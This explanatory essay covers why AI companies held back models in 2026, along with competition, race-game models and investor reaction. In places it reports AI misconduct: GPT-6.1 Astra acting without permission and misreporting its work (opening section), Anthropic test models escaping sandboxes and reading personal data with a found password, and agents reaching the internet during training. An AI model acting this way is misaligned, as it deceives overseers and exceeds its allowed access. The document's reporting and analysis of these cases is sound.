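OpenAI found two kinds of failure in its alignment tests. The model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described the second problem as "higher levels of deception". Deception here need not mean that the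 model intended to mislead anyone, but a user who is wrongly told that an agent has run a test suite is worse off either way.

The two failures make each other more serious. If an agent oversteps its instructions and says so, the user can undo the damage and take away its permissions, but if it leaves that out of its report, the user may find out only when something breaks.

Jain told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than its predecessor and still better than a model OpenAI had already sold. Jain gave no scores that would settle this and did not say what the "bar" was. A company that requires each model to be at least as well aligned as the last would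 hold back any version that regressed, even one that might have met a fixed standard.

Several numbers in the press coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra are about other models. Mint discussed it alongside the UK AI Security Institute's findings on simulated supply-chain attacks, but those attack rates were for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September with its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities limited to testers. The agent that got onto the internet during training on 20 September was also running on a different model. Mint reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff should have paused the run much sooner unless they had shown that the alert was false.

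OpenAI kept releasing other models. On 29 September, the day after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said performed close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the cost (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). *OpenAI lancia GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) reported OpenAI's claims that the new model was better than GPT-6 Sol at following explicit restrictions and at admitting when a search tool was not working. Failures of this kind are close to the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use, and not with the withheld version, so the comparison does not support the article's conclusion that Sol brought customers most of the withheld model's capabilities without its risks.

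The launch of Sol shows that the hold applied to one model and not to everything OpenAI had developed for the 6.1 series. If Sol really was better behaved, a working safety review should have passed it and failed the other model at about the same time. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI supplied both results.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression. That investigation could be more valuable than the delay. If a reward for finishing hard tasks had also taught the model to ignore limits, for example, OpenAI could change the reward before training the next version. The cancellation left only a short gap for customers, who got GPT-6.2 Astra between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. The exact figure depends on which day in October OpenAI had planned to launch it.

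### Anthropic's three holds of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, disclosed three separate holds, though many readers heard of only one. Only the hold on pretraining was set at six weeks, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explained. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by describing a six-week delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, combined with limits on its use by employees, but the passages it quoted do not give six weeks for either.

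| What Anthropic held back | What it doubted | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | Whether its weights were secure enough and its alignment work good enough | January 2027 or later, if progress does not satisfy the company |
| General release of new frontier models | Whether its misuse classifiers were good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Whether its testing, monitoring and controls were sufficient | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened them |

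The pretraining delay is the best documented. Anthropic had already said in its stock-market prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The essay added alignment as a reason. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic acted on a general judgement that the next model would need better protection.

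Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, Mathur reported. It was also replacing outside software with its own versions and improving the data and tasks it trains on. The figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret because it combines trivial faults with any that could have let a thief reach the weights. Smaller-scale research continued during the six-week delay, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

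Anthropic paused general releases because of a more specific finding, that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it believed more capable models require. These classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of dangerous use, such as planning a cyberattack. The pause, which pushed back some launches, is closer to a release hold in the strict sense, because the models were apparently nearing release and the doubt was about a safeguard the company can test. Amodei said only that the pause had begun "recently". Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, may have come out before it began, or Anthropic may have decided that the existing classifiers were good enough for them.

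The limit on internal use is the only one of these holds that applied to a working model before its release. Amodei described it in the past tense, as a step Anthropic took while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, so it may have ended by the time the public heard of it. As explained earlier, this kind of restriction can prevent damage that a release hold cannot. It probably also slowed the work of Anthropic staff who would otherwise have used the model.

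All three differ from a pause Anthropic made in the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. NDTV, citing the prospectus, added that four models got out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error in a test run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments. In the summer it had evidence of actual harm, which is a much easier basis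 for stopping than the general concern it gave in November.

### Are these holds publicity?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of signalling "most powerful", and whether the talk of danger might conceal a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to everyone who wanted it, a restricted release would have made the shortage look like responsible behaviour.

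Some evidence supports the shortage theory. R&D World pointed out that in the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had closed its video generator Sora to free up chips, and Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers use Claude through outside agent programs, citing limited capacity. Claude's website had been available 98.73 per cent of the time over 90 days, meaning it was down for about 27 hours. A company short of capacity has a commercial reason to limit a large, expensive model to a few dozen big customers.

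Tech Trenches extends the suspicion to regulation, arguing that the laws Anthropic wants would make frontier development more expensive, for instance by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one. A company that has just raised $81 billion in a stock offering can afford this, but a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead with far less money. The draft bill that Anthropic had privately promoted in Washington set the threshold for halting a model at an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. On this view, the holds make Anthropic look like the obvious company to write rules that would restrict its rivals more than itself.

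The timing also looks suspicious. Amodei's September essay appeared ten days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay appeared eleven days after the company listed its shares. A piece on AI building itself, co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, appeared three days after the company filed confidentially for that listing. Tech Trenches says it cannot prove that anyone planned the timing, and that it does not need to prove this.

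The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that often launches products and raises money will often publish close to one of those events. Tech Trenches lists five launches and financing events between the start of June and the end of November. About 45 per cent of the days in those six months fall within eleven days of at least one of them, so three randomly chosen dates would all fall that close about 9 per cent of the time. That figure makes the coincidence look less likely than it is, because the eleven-day window was taken from the same dates it is used to test.

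A company's motive for holding back a model does not settle whether the danger was real, and a hold that brings good publicity can still be the right decision. It should be judged by whether the evidence would have justified it without any publicity. For Mythos Preview, there is a reasonable case that it would have. thezvi argues that Anthropic had shown enough real bugs, and had won the cooperation of enough large technology and security firms, that inventing a danger would have quickly backfired. Those firms had engineers who could check whether the reported flaws were in their own products. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve also reportedly warned large banks about the model, although officials may have relied on Anthropic's claims.

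Anthropic could have limited Mythos Preview to a few partners both because it was short of computing power and because it had safety concerns. The sequence of events doesn't distinguish between these reasons, since safeguards and capacity could both have improved by June. It would help to know whether Anthropic turned away trustworthy defenders because it lacked the chips to serve them.

The charge that Anthropic was seeking publicity has more force for the November pretraining delay. The delay affected no product that customers could buy, and Anthropic alone will decide when its progress is satisfactory. But even Tech Trenches accepts that something probably changed, because the delay also appeared in the prospectus, and a company that makes false statements to investors can face legal consequences. In the prospectus, Anthropic presented safety measures as a threat to its revenue and competitive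 position. It described the delay first as a warning and later as an example of leadership, which suggests that it used a real decision for publicity rather than inventing one.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the case that least fits the charge of seeking admiration. The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said publicly that its newest model misreported its own work more often than the model it was meant to replace. OpenAI could also say that the new model was more persistent, but a company seeking admiration would more naturally announce that a model was too capable than that it was unreliable.

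Amodei points to safeguards that hurt Anthropic and win it no such praise. He told a critic in October that the company's biology safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice for reasons outsiders cannot easily see. That seems about right, so each hold needs its own evidence.

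### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders rarely see the test results in a form they can evaluate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, noted that Anthropic did not report a false-positive rate for Mythos Preview on any cybersecurity test, according to R&D World. This rate measures how often a tool reports a problem where none exists. A model that finds 100 real flaws in 110 reports would be very useful to an attacker, but if the same 100 were scattered among 10,000 reports, the attacker would need months to check them. Khlaaf also pointed out that Anthropic had compared Mythos with its own earlier models but not with the programs engineers already use to scan code for flaws. Without this information, outsiders could tell from the demonstrations that the model was dangerous, but not how much danger it added.

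In its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic argued that human researchers, not AI, had produced the advances behind the model's capabilities. It called its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*), because the details would reveal how the advance worked. External reviewers received more information. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn studying how fast its models were improving, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Readers of such reports have to trust the reviewers' judgement as well as the company's.

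Companies disclose even less about their pass marks than about their scores. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss. If OpenAI had published the bar and the score, outsiders could have seen whether it would have released a slightly better model, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the same bar seven weeks later or a lower one. Unless a company publishes both, it can relax its standard from one month to the next without outsiders being able to tell from its announcements.

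Dates are similarly hard to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for pretraining in November, and nobody outside will necessarily see the run begin. Embedded evaluators could confirm both if their terms allowed it. Even less evidence is available in Meta's case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was also suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so the example supported his argument that companies can manage on their own. Without the planned date, the test results and details of the repairs, outsiders cannot distinguish such a delay from an ordinary late product.

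The public record includes only the holds that companies have disclosed. Anthropic revealed its 2022 decision about Claude only the following year, and the limit on internal use only after imposing it. Other companies may have dropped models after a bad test without telling anyone, so the known cases may understate how often safety evidence changes a decision. But the public also doesn't learn that a company released a model over its testers' objections unless something goes wrong. OpenAI described its testers' unease about the GPT-4o update only after users had complained about it.

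## How competition and revenue enter the decision

OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date for GPT-4o when the company's safety staff began testing the model in spring 2024. The leaders had also invited employees to a launch party, The Washington Post reported that July. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, which it completed in one week.

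A member of the team responsible said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but conceded that the timing had been tight and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A company spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference because executives wanted to release it first, according to a Wall Street Journal report of September 2024. The Journal also reported that testing lasted nine days and that staff had no time to double-check their work. An analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August 2024 report on the model rated its persuasion risk as medium, a level at which the company's framework allowed release.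 Slower testing might therefore not have stopped the launch, but OpenAI would have had the later analysis before releasing the model.

A fixed launch date matters most when the safety results are inconclusive. If no date is set, the company can respond to a doubt by running another test, but once it has booked a launch event and briefed its customers, somebody has to ask for a postponement. The burden of proof can then shift to the testers, even if nobody decided that it should.

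A company can avoid this by announcing a model without a release date. Google did so on 30 September 2026, when it gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners with no timetable for a public release, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). It opened the model to everyone two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). If the partners had found a serious problem, Google could have delayed the public release without breaking a public promise. The months of delay before the announcement may have had nothing to do with safety.

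### Less time for testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for the upcoming o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

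OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported that testers sometimes worked on an earlier version of a model than the one customers received. OpenAI said the two were basically identical.

Automation is a reasonable justification for shorter testing when the tests already exist, since a program may do in an hour what once took a person a week. It helps less with failures that nobody has thought to look for, such as the sycophancy of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of how well a company has tested for known dangers, but a better measure of its chance of discovering unknown ones.

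The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock-market prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches). At twice the speed, models improve as much during an eight-week laboratory trial as they used to in 16 weeks. A company that keeps its testing time unchanged may therefore be testing models that are further behind its newest ones.

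Google's releases also came close together. It made Gemini 4 Carbon widely available on 10 November, launched Hydrogen on 12 November and presented Neon on 18 November, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4, o familie de patru modele AI*. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. This does not prove that Google hurried its tests, because it could have tested the models at the same time and reused safeguards. Google says Neon has the same level of protection against severe misuse as Carbon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

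Testers clearly had more time in some cases in 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the public for four months, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that a company can delay a release despite schedule pressure, but they are weak evidence of how long testers get when no alarming result appears.

### When a rival releases first

A rival's launch raises the cost of waiting. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, testing first is worth 65.5, after subtracting 10 for the delay, and releasing now is worth 45. Testing first is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than 30.5. If a rival is about to take most of the customers and the delay costs 50, testing first is worth only 25.5, and the company does better to release. But much of the company's loss would be the rival's gain, and customers would still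 have a product, so the delay may cost society far less than it costs the company.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that by holding back the first Claude for roughly six months, Anthropic had arguably given up the chance to have ChatGPT's success itself. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI's executives, by contrast, brought ChatGPT's launch forward, partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first, The New York Times reported in February 2023.

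ChatGPT then put pressure on Google. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team, who concluded that Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, was not ready. She replied that she had added risks to the evaluation and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He didn't say that OpenAI would shorten its safety tests, but an earlier release date leaves less time for them unless the product is already finished.

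A company that releases a model late does not always lose its place. Mills (2026) noted in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Gemini 4 arrived after a long gap at the top of Google's range. By the end of November, the investment bank Jefferies counted Neon among the top-tier frontier models. Unlike a company that sells only AI, Google has a large advertising business to support it while it catches up.

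### Revenue and investors

Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (an S-1 is the prospectus a company files before listing shares in the United States). If delaying a model slows growth, the company still has to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy, which totals roughly $800 billion according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

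Anthropic could probably still afford a short delay. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks, and its existing models would keep selling while a new one was held back. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, a six-week wait would cost about $770 million, less than 1 per cent of the $131 billion that thezvi says the company had on hand.

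The loss would be much larger if customers left and did not return. thezvi thinks Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter partly because its models compared badly with OpenAI's, though seasonal changes in demand may also have contributed. If that is right, customers can switch within months, and a company has reason to fear even a temporary gap in quality.

Shareholders have limited power to force a release at Anthropic. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus lets the founders run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh its stated mission against profit. Investors can still make it harder for the company to raise money, and a falling share price makes it harder to attract staff who expect part of their pay in shares. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS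 News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Revenue can also give a company a reason to be careful. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. Amodei argues that good practices also spread through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after hearing this a few times, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best when Anthropic is the leading company.

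Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one for better safety practices and one for more powerful AI. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer. Hiring probably spreads practices that are cheap and visible, such as publishing research on safeguards, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

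### Rules that refer to rivals

A competitor clause lets a company relax or drop a safeguard because of what rivals have done or how close they are. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. This last condition would keep two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other endlessly, because only the one with stronger safeguards could use it. But that company could still lower its safeguards almost to the other's level.

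Anthropic's policy had a similar provision while the company still pledged to pause. A footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This was an exception to the main rule, which required Anthropic to stop.

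The February 2026 rewrite reversed that order. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if the company lacked a "significant lead" over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company did not think it made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

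The argument for such clauses is that one company pausing alone may achieve little. If a careful company stops for a year while three others continue, the public still faces the danger from those three. The careful company loses customers, researchers and influence over any rules that governments write. It also loses access to the most advanced models, which safety researchers need to study. In the worst case, the pause's only effect is that the company least willing to wait develops powerful AI first. Amodei makes the same argument about countries, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

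The main objection is that every company can use the others' releases to justify its own. Suppose five companies release similar models, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first release raises the total risk from zero to 5 per cent, and the fifth raises it from 18.5 to 22.6 per cent. The fifth company can truthfully say that most of the risk was already there. If all five are preparing their releases at the same time, each can regard itself as the fifth, and none takes responsibility for the total risk.

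A company also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. It knows its own unreleased models but not those of its rivals, and it has a financial reason to assume its rivals are close. The gap between the leading US companies is rarely more than a few months, and Amodei says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a few months does not count as a significant lead, the duty to delay would almost never apply.

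Anthropic has been more cautious than that reading would require. It delayed pretraining in November 2026 even though its rivals were close and had not promised to wait. But customers and governments cannot rely on a voluntary delay as they could have relied on a pledge. OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it requires a public announcement and a comparison of safeguards. It is also narrower, since it adjusts protections in one area of danger rather than making every delay depend on who is ahead.

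### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how such a race can lead teams to take risks that none of them would choose alone. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

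The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Taking slightly less care improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of care. If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each of the n teams chooses the equilibrium level s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the equilibrium depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. The leader can then set its level of care as high as Δ/e, again capped at 1. If it took more care, the second team would find it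 worthwhile to cut its own and overtake.

When μ is 1, the greatest possible difference in skill matters as much as the difference between full care and none. Those formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
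| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all these cases, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and therefore less to lose by making its own victory unsafe. When skills are known, extra teams also reduce the leader's likely margin. But if each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds losing, an additional team can reduce the danger, because the best team in a larger group is likely to be more skilled and so can take more care and still win.

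More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to take less care. Teams that know nothing must allow for being far ahead or hopelessly behind, in which case taking less care would gain them nothing. Publishing benchmark scores may therefore do harm as well as good. A large known lead makes the race safer, since a leader who is ahead by at least e can take full care. Anthropic's rule that it will delay only with a significant lead resembles the leader's behaviour in this equilibrium.

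The percentages do not estimate the danger from real AI companies. The model has a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new products every few months and can lose customers over a bad one. The model's teams also know exactly how much danger remains at their level of care. When the evidence is inconclusive, the most optimistic company is likely to release first, even if every company means to be careful. If five companies independently test the same unsafe design and each has a 10 per cent chance of clearing it by mistake, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

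The teams in the model cannot make binding agreements either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, so that none would lose its commercial position by taking more time. Outside evaluators would check that each company kept its word. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. In the model's terms, a reliable agreement would remove the reward for taking less care, so it would be less dangerous for teams to know how close the others are.

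### Anthropic's share price

Investors did not appear to punish Anthropic for caution on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next training run. He also said that holding back models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", Scripps News reported. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent that day, to $106.45.

This is evidence that investors do not always punish a delay at once, but it is very weak evidence that they reward one, because much else happened on the same day. The Nasdaq index rose 1.4 per cent as technology shares recovered from a turbulent month, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike gained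 10.1 and 8.3 per cent, and that Alphabet, which owns Google, gained 7.4 per cent after the Jefferies note.

Any of the other news about Anthropic may have mattered more to investors than a training schedule. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the stock at that day's close, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy it. The investment bank Baird began covering the company with a favourable rating and a price target of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reported that Anthropic had also published four papers on theoretical attacks against widely used encryption methods. Rumours of a breakthrough in that field had circulated over the weekend.

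Investors could also have already read about the training delay in the prospectus of 26 October. Share prices react to what investors did not already expect, and the essay mainly added the exact length of the delay, the pause in general releases and Amodei's proposals for legislation. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares opened about 7 per cent higher, so more than half of the day's gain came after the market opened.

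The rise came on the stock's seventh day of trading, so there was little history to judge it against. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported that the shares fell more than 10 per cent on the second day, during a wider sell-off in AI companies. They reached a low of $73.85 on 25 November, below the offering price of $83, and had risen 24 per cent from that low before the essay appeared. On 3 December they set a record of $122.18, in a run of six daily gains that had begun before the announcement, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

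The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Based on the share count implied by CNA's figures, Anthropic's value rose by about $190 billion in one day, more than 11 times its third-quarter revenue. Delaying one training run by six weeks is unlikely to have changed the company's prospects by that much. Even if the essay pleased investors, they may have liked the idea of rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, or taken the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its position.

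Google, a major rival, kept releasing models in November, after Amodei's September call for a slower pace. All of those releases came before Anthropic's essay, so they cannot show that Google used the announced delay to get ahead. A delay in pretraining takes months to affect what customers can buy, so any commercial cost would appear in 2027, when customers could compare a later Claude with whatever Google and OpenAI had released in the meantime.

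## Why one postponement leads to another

OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 twice in the summer of 2025. Inc. Russia reported that in April, Altman had promised extra safety evaluations before a release in the coming months. OpenAI first aimed for June, but Altman then moved the release to later in the summer, saying only that the researchers had achieved something unexpected and impressive.

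On 11 July, a week before the new date, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not yet know how long this would take. According to Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*, he added that nobody could recall the weights once they were out. The same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming benchmarks, so the delay had an obvious commercial cost.

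OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had missed. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the main safety test. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so OpenAI trained the larger version, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at biological and cybersecurity tasks. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. It is unclear how much of this work took place after 11 July.

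OpenAI apparently delayed the model in June to improve it, then delayed it again in July to check whether it was safe. The second delay therefore did not happen simply because OpenAI had misjudged how long one task would take. The July delay had no end date but was still short, probably because the testers only had to find out whether an attacker could train the model past a known threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and the training pauses of 2026

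The holds of 2026 began with the Hugging Face break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down the service it used in training to run programs in separate containers. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, then reviewed its other research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

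On 7 August, while this work was under way, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra. It would test the model more and slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, and it gave no release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding also prolonged the hold that had begun with a break-in, because it raised the standard that the paused work had to meet. OpenAI now required its strictest security for anything involving Astra, and monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that many workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems.

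The largest reinforcement learning run was also still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The restricted rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

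OpenAI had used those weeks to test Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the safeguards against misuse. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

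On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had disclosed the pause by 25 September, three days before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It did not say publicly when the pause had ended until 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. That paper dates the restart of reinforcement learning and internal use to 1 October, in a passage quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause had therefore lasted 11 days, and OpenAI disclosed its end date three weeks after training resumed.

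### What makes a hold longer

A company that uses a hold to look for faults will probably find some. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its training environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and OpenAI made repairs before resuming. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

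Each repair needs testing, which can lead to another repair. Suppose a round of testing and repair takes two weeks and has a 60 per cent chance of revealing a fault that requires another round. The hold will last five weeks on average. If the first round reveals such a fault, the company can expect to wait another five weeks, because its position is the same as at the start. A company that announces a two-week delay each round will have to extend 60 per cent of those delays, even if it does nothing wrong. In practice, the chance of finding a serious fault should fall with each round. If it doesn't, the repairs are probably missing the cause, and the company should consider dropping that version.

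Repairs also change the model, so earlier test results describe an older version. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted what the model would refuse and tightened its default cybersecurity restrictions, and acknowledged that the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. A company can save time by repeating only the tests a repair should affect, but it may then miss other changes, because further training can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Repeating every test after every change could make the hold very long.

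The list of tests can also grow during a hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal access to a model after staff saw failures that its existing tests had missed. The company then built new tests from those failures, which is sensible but gives the next version more tests to pass.

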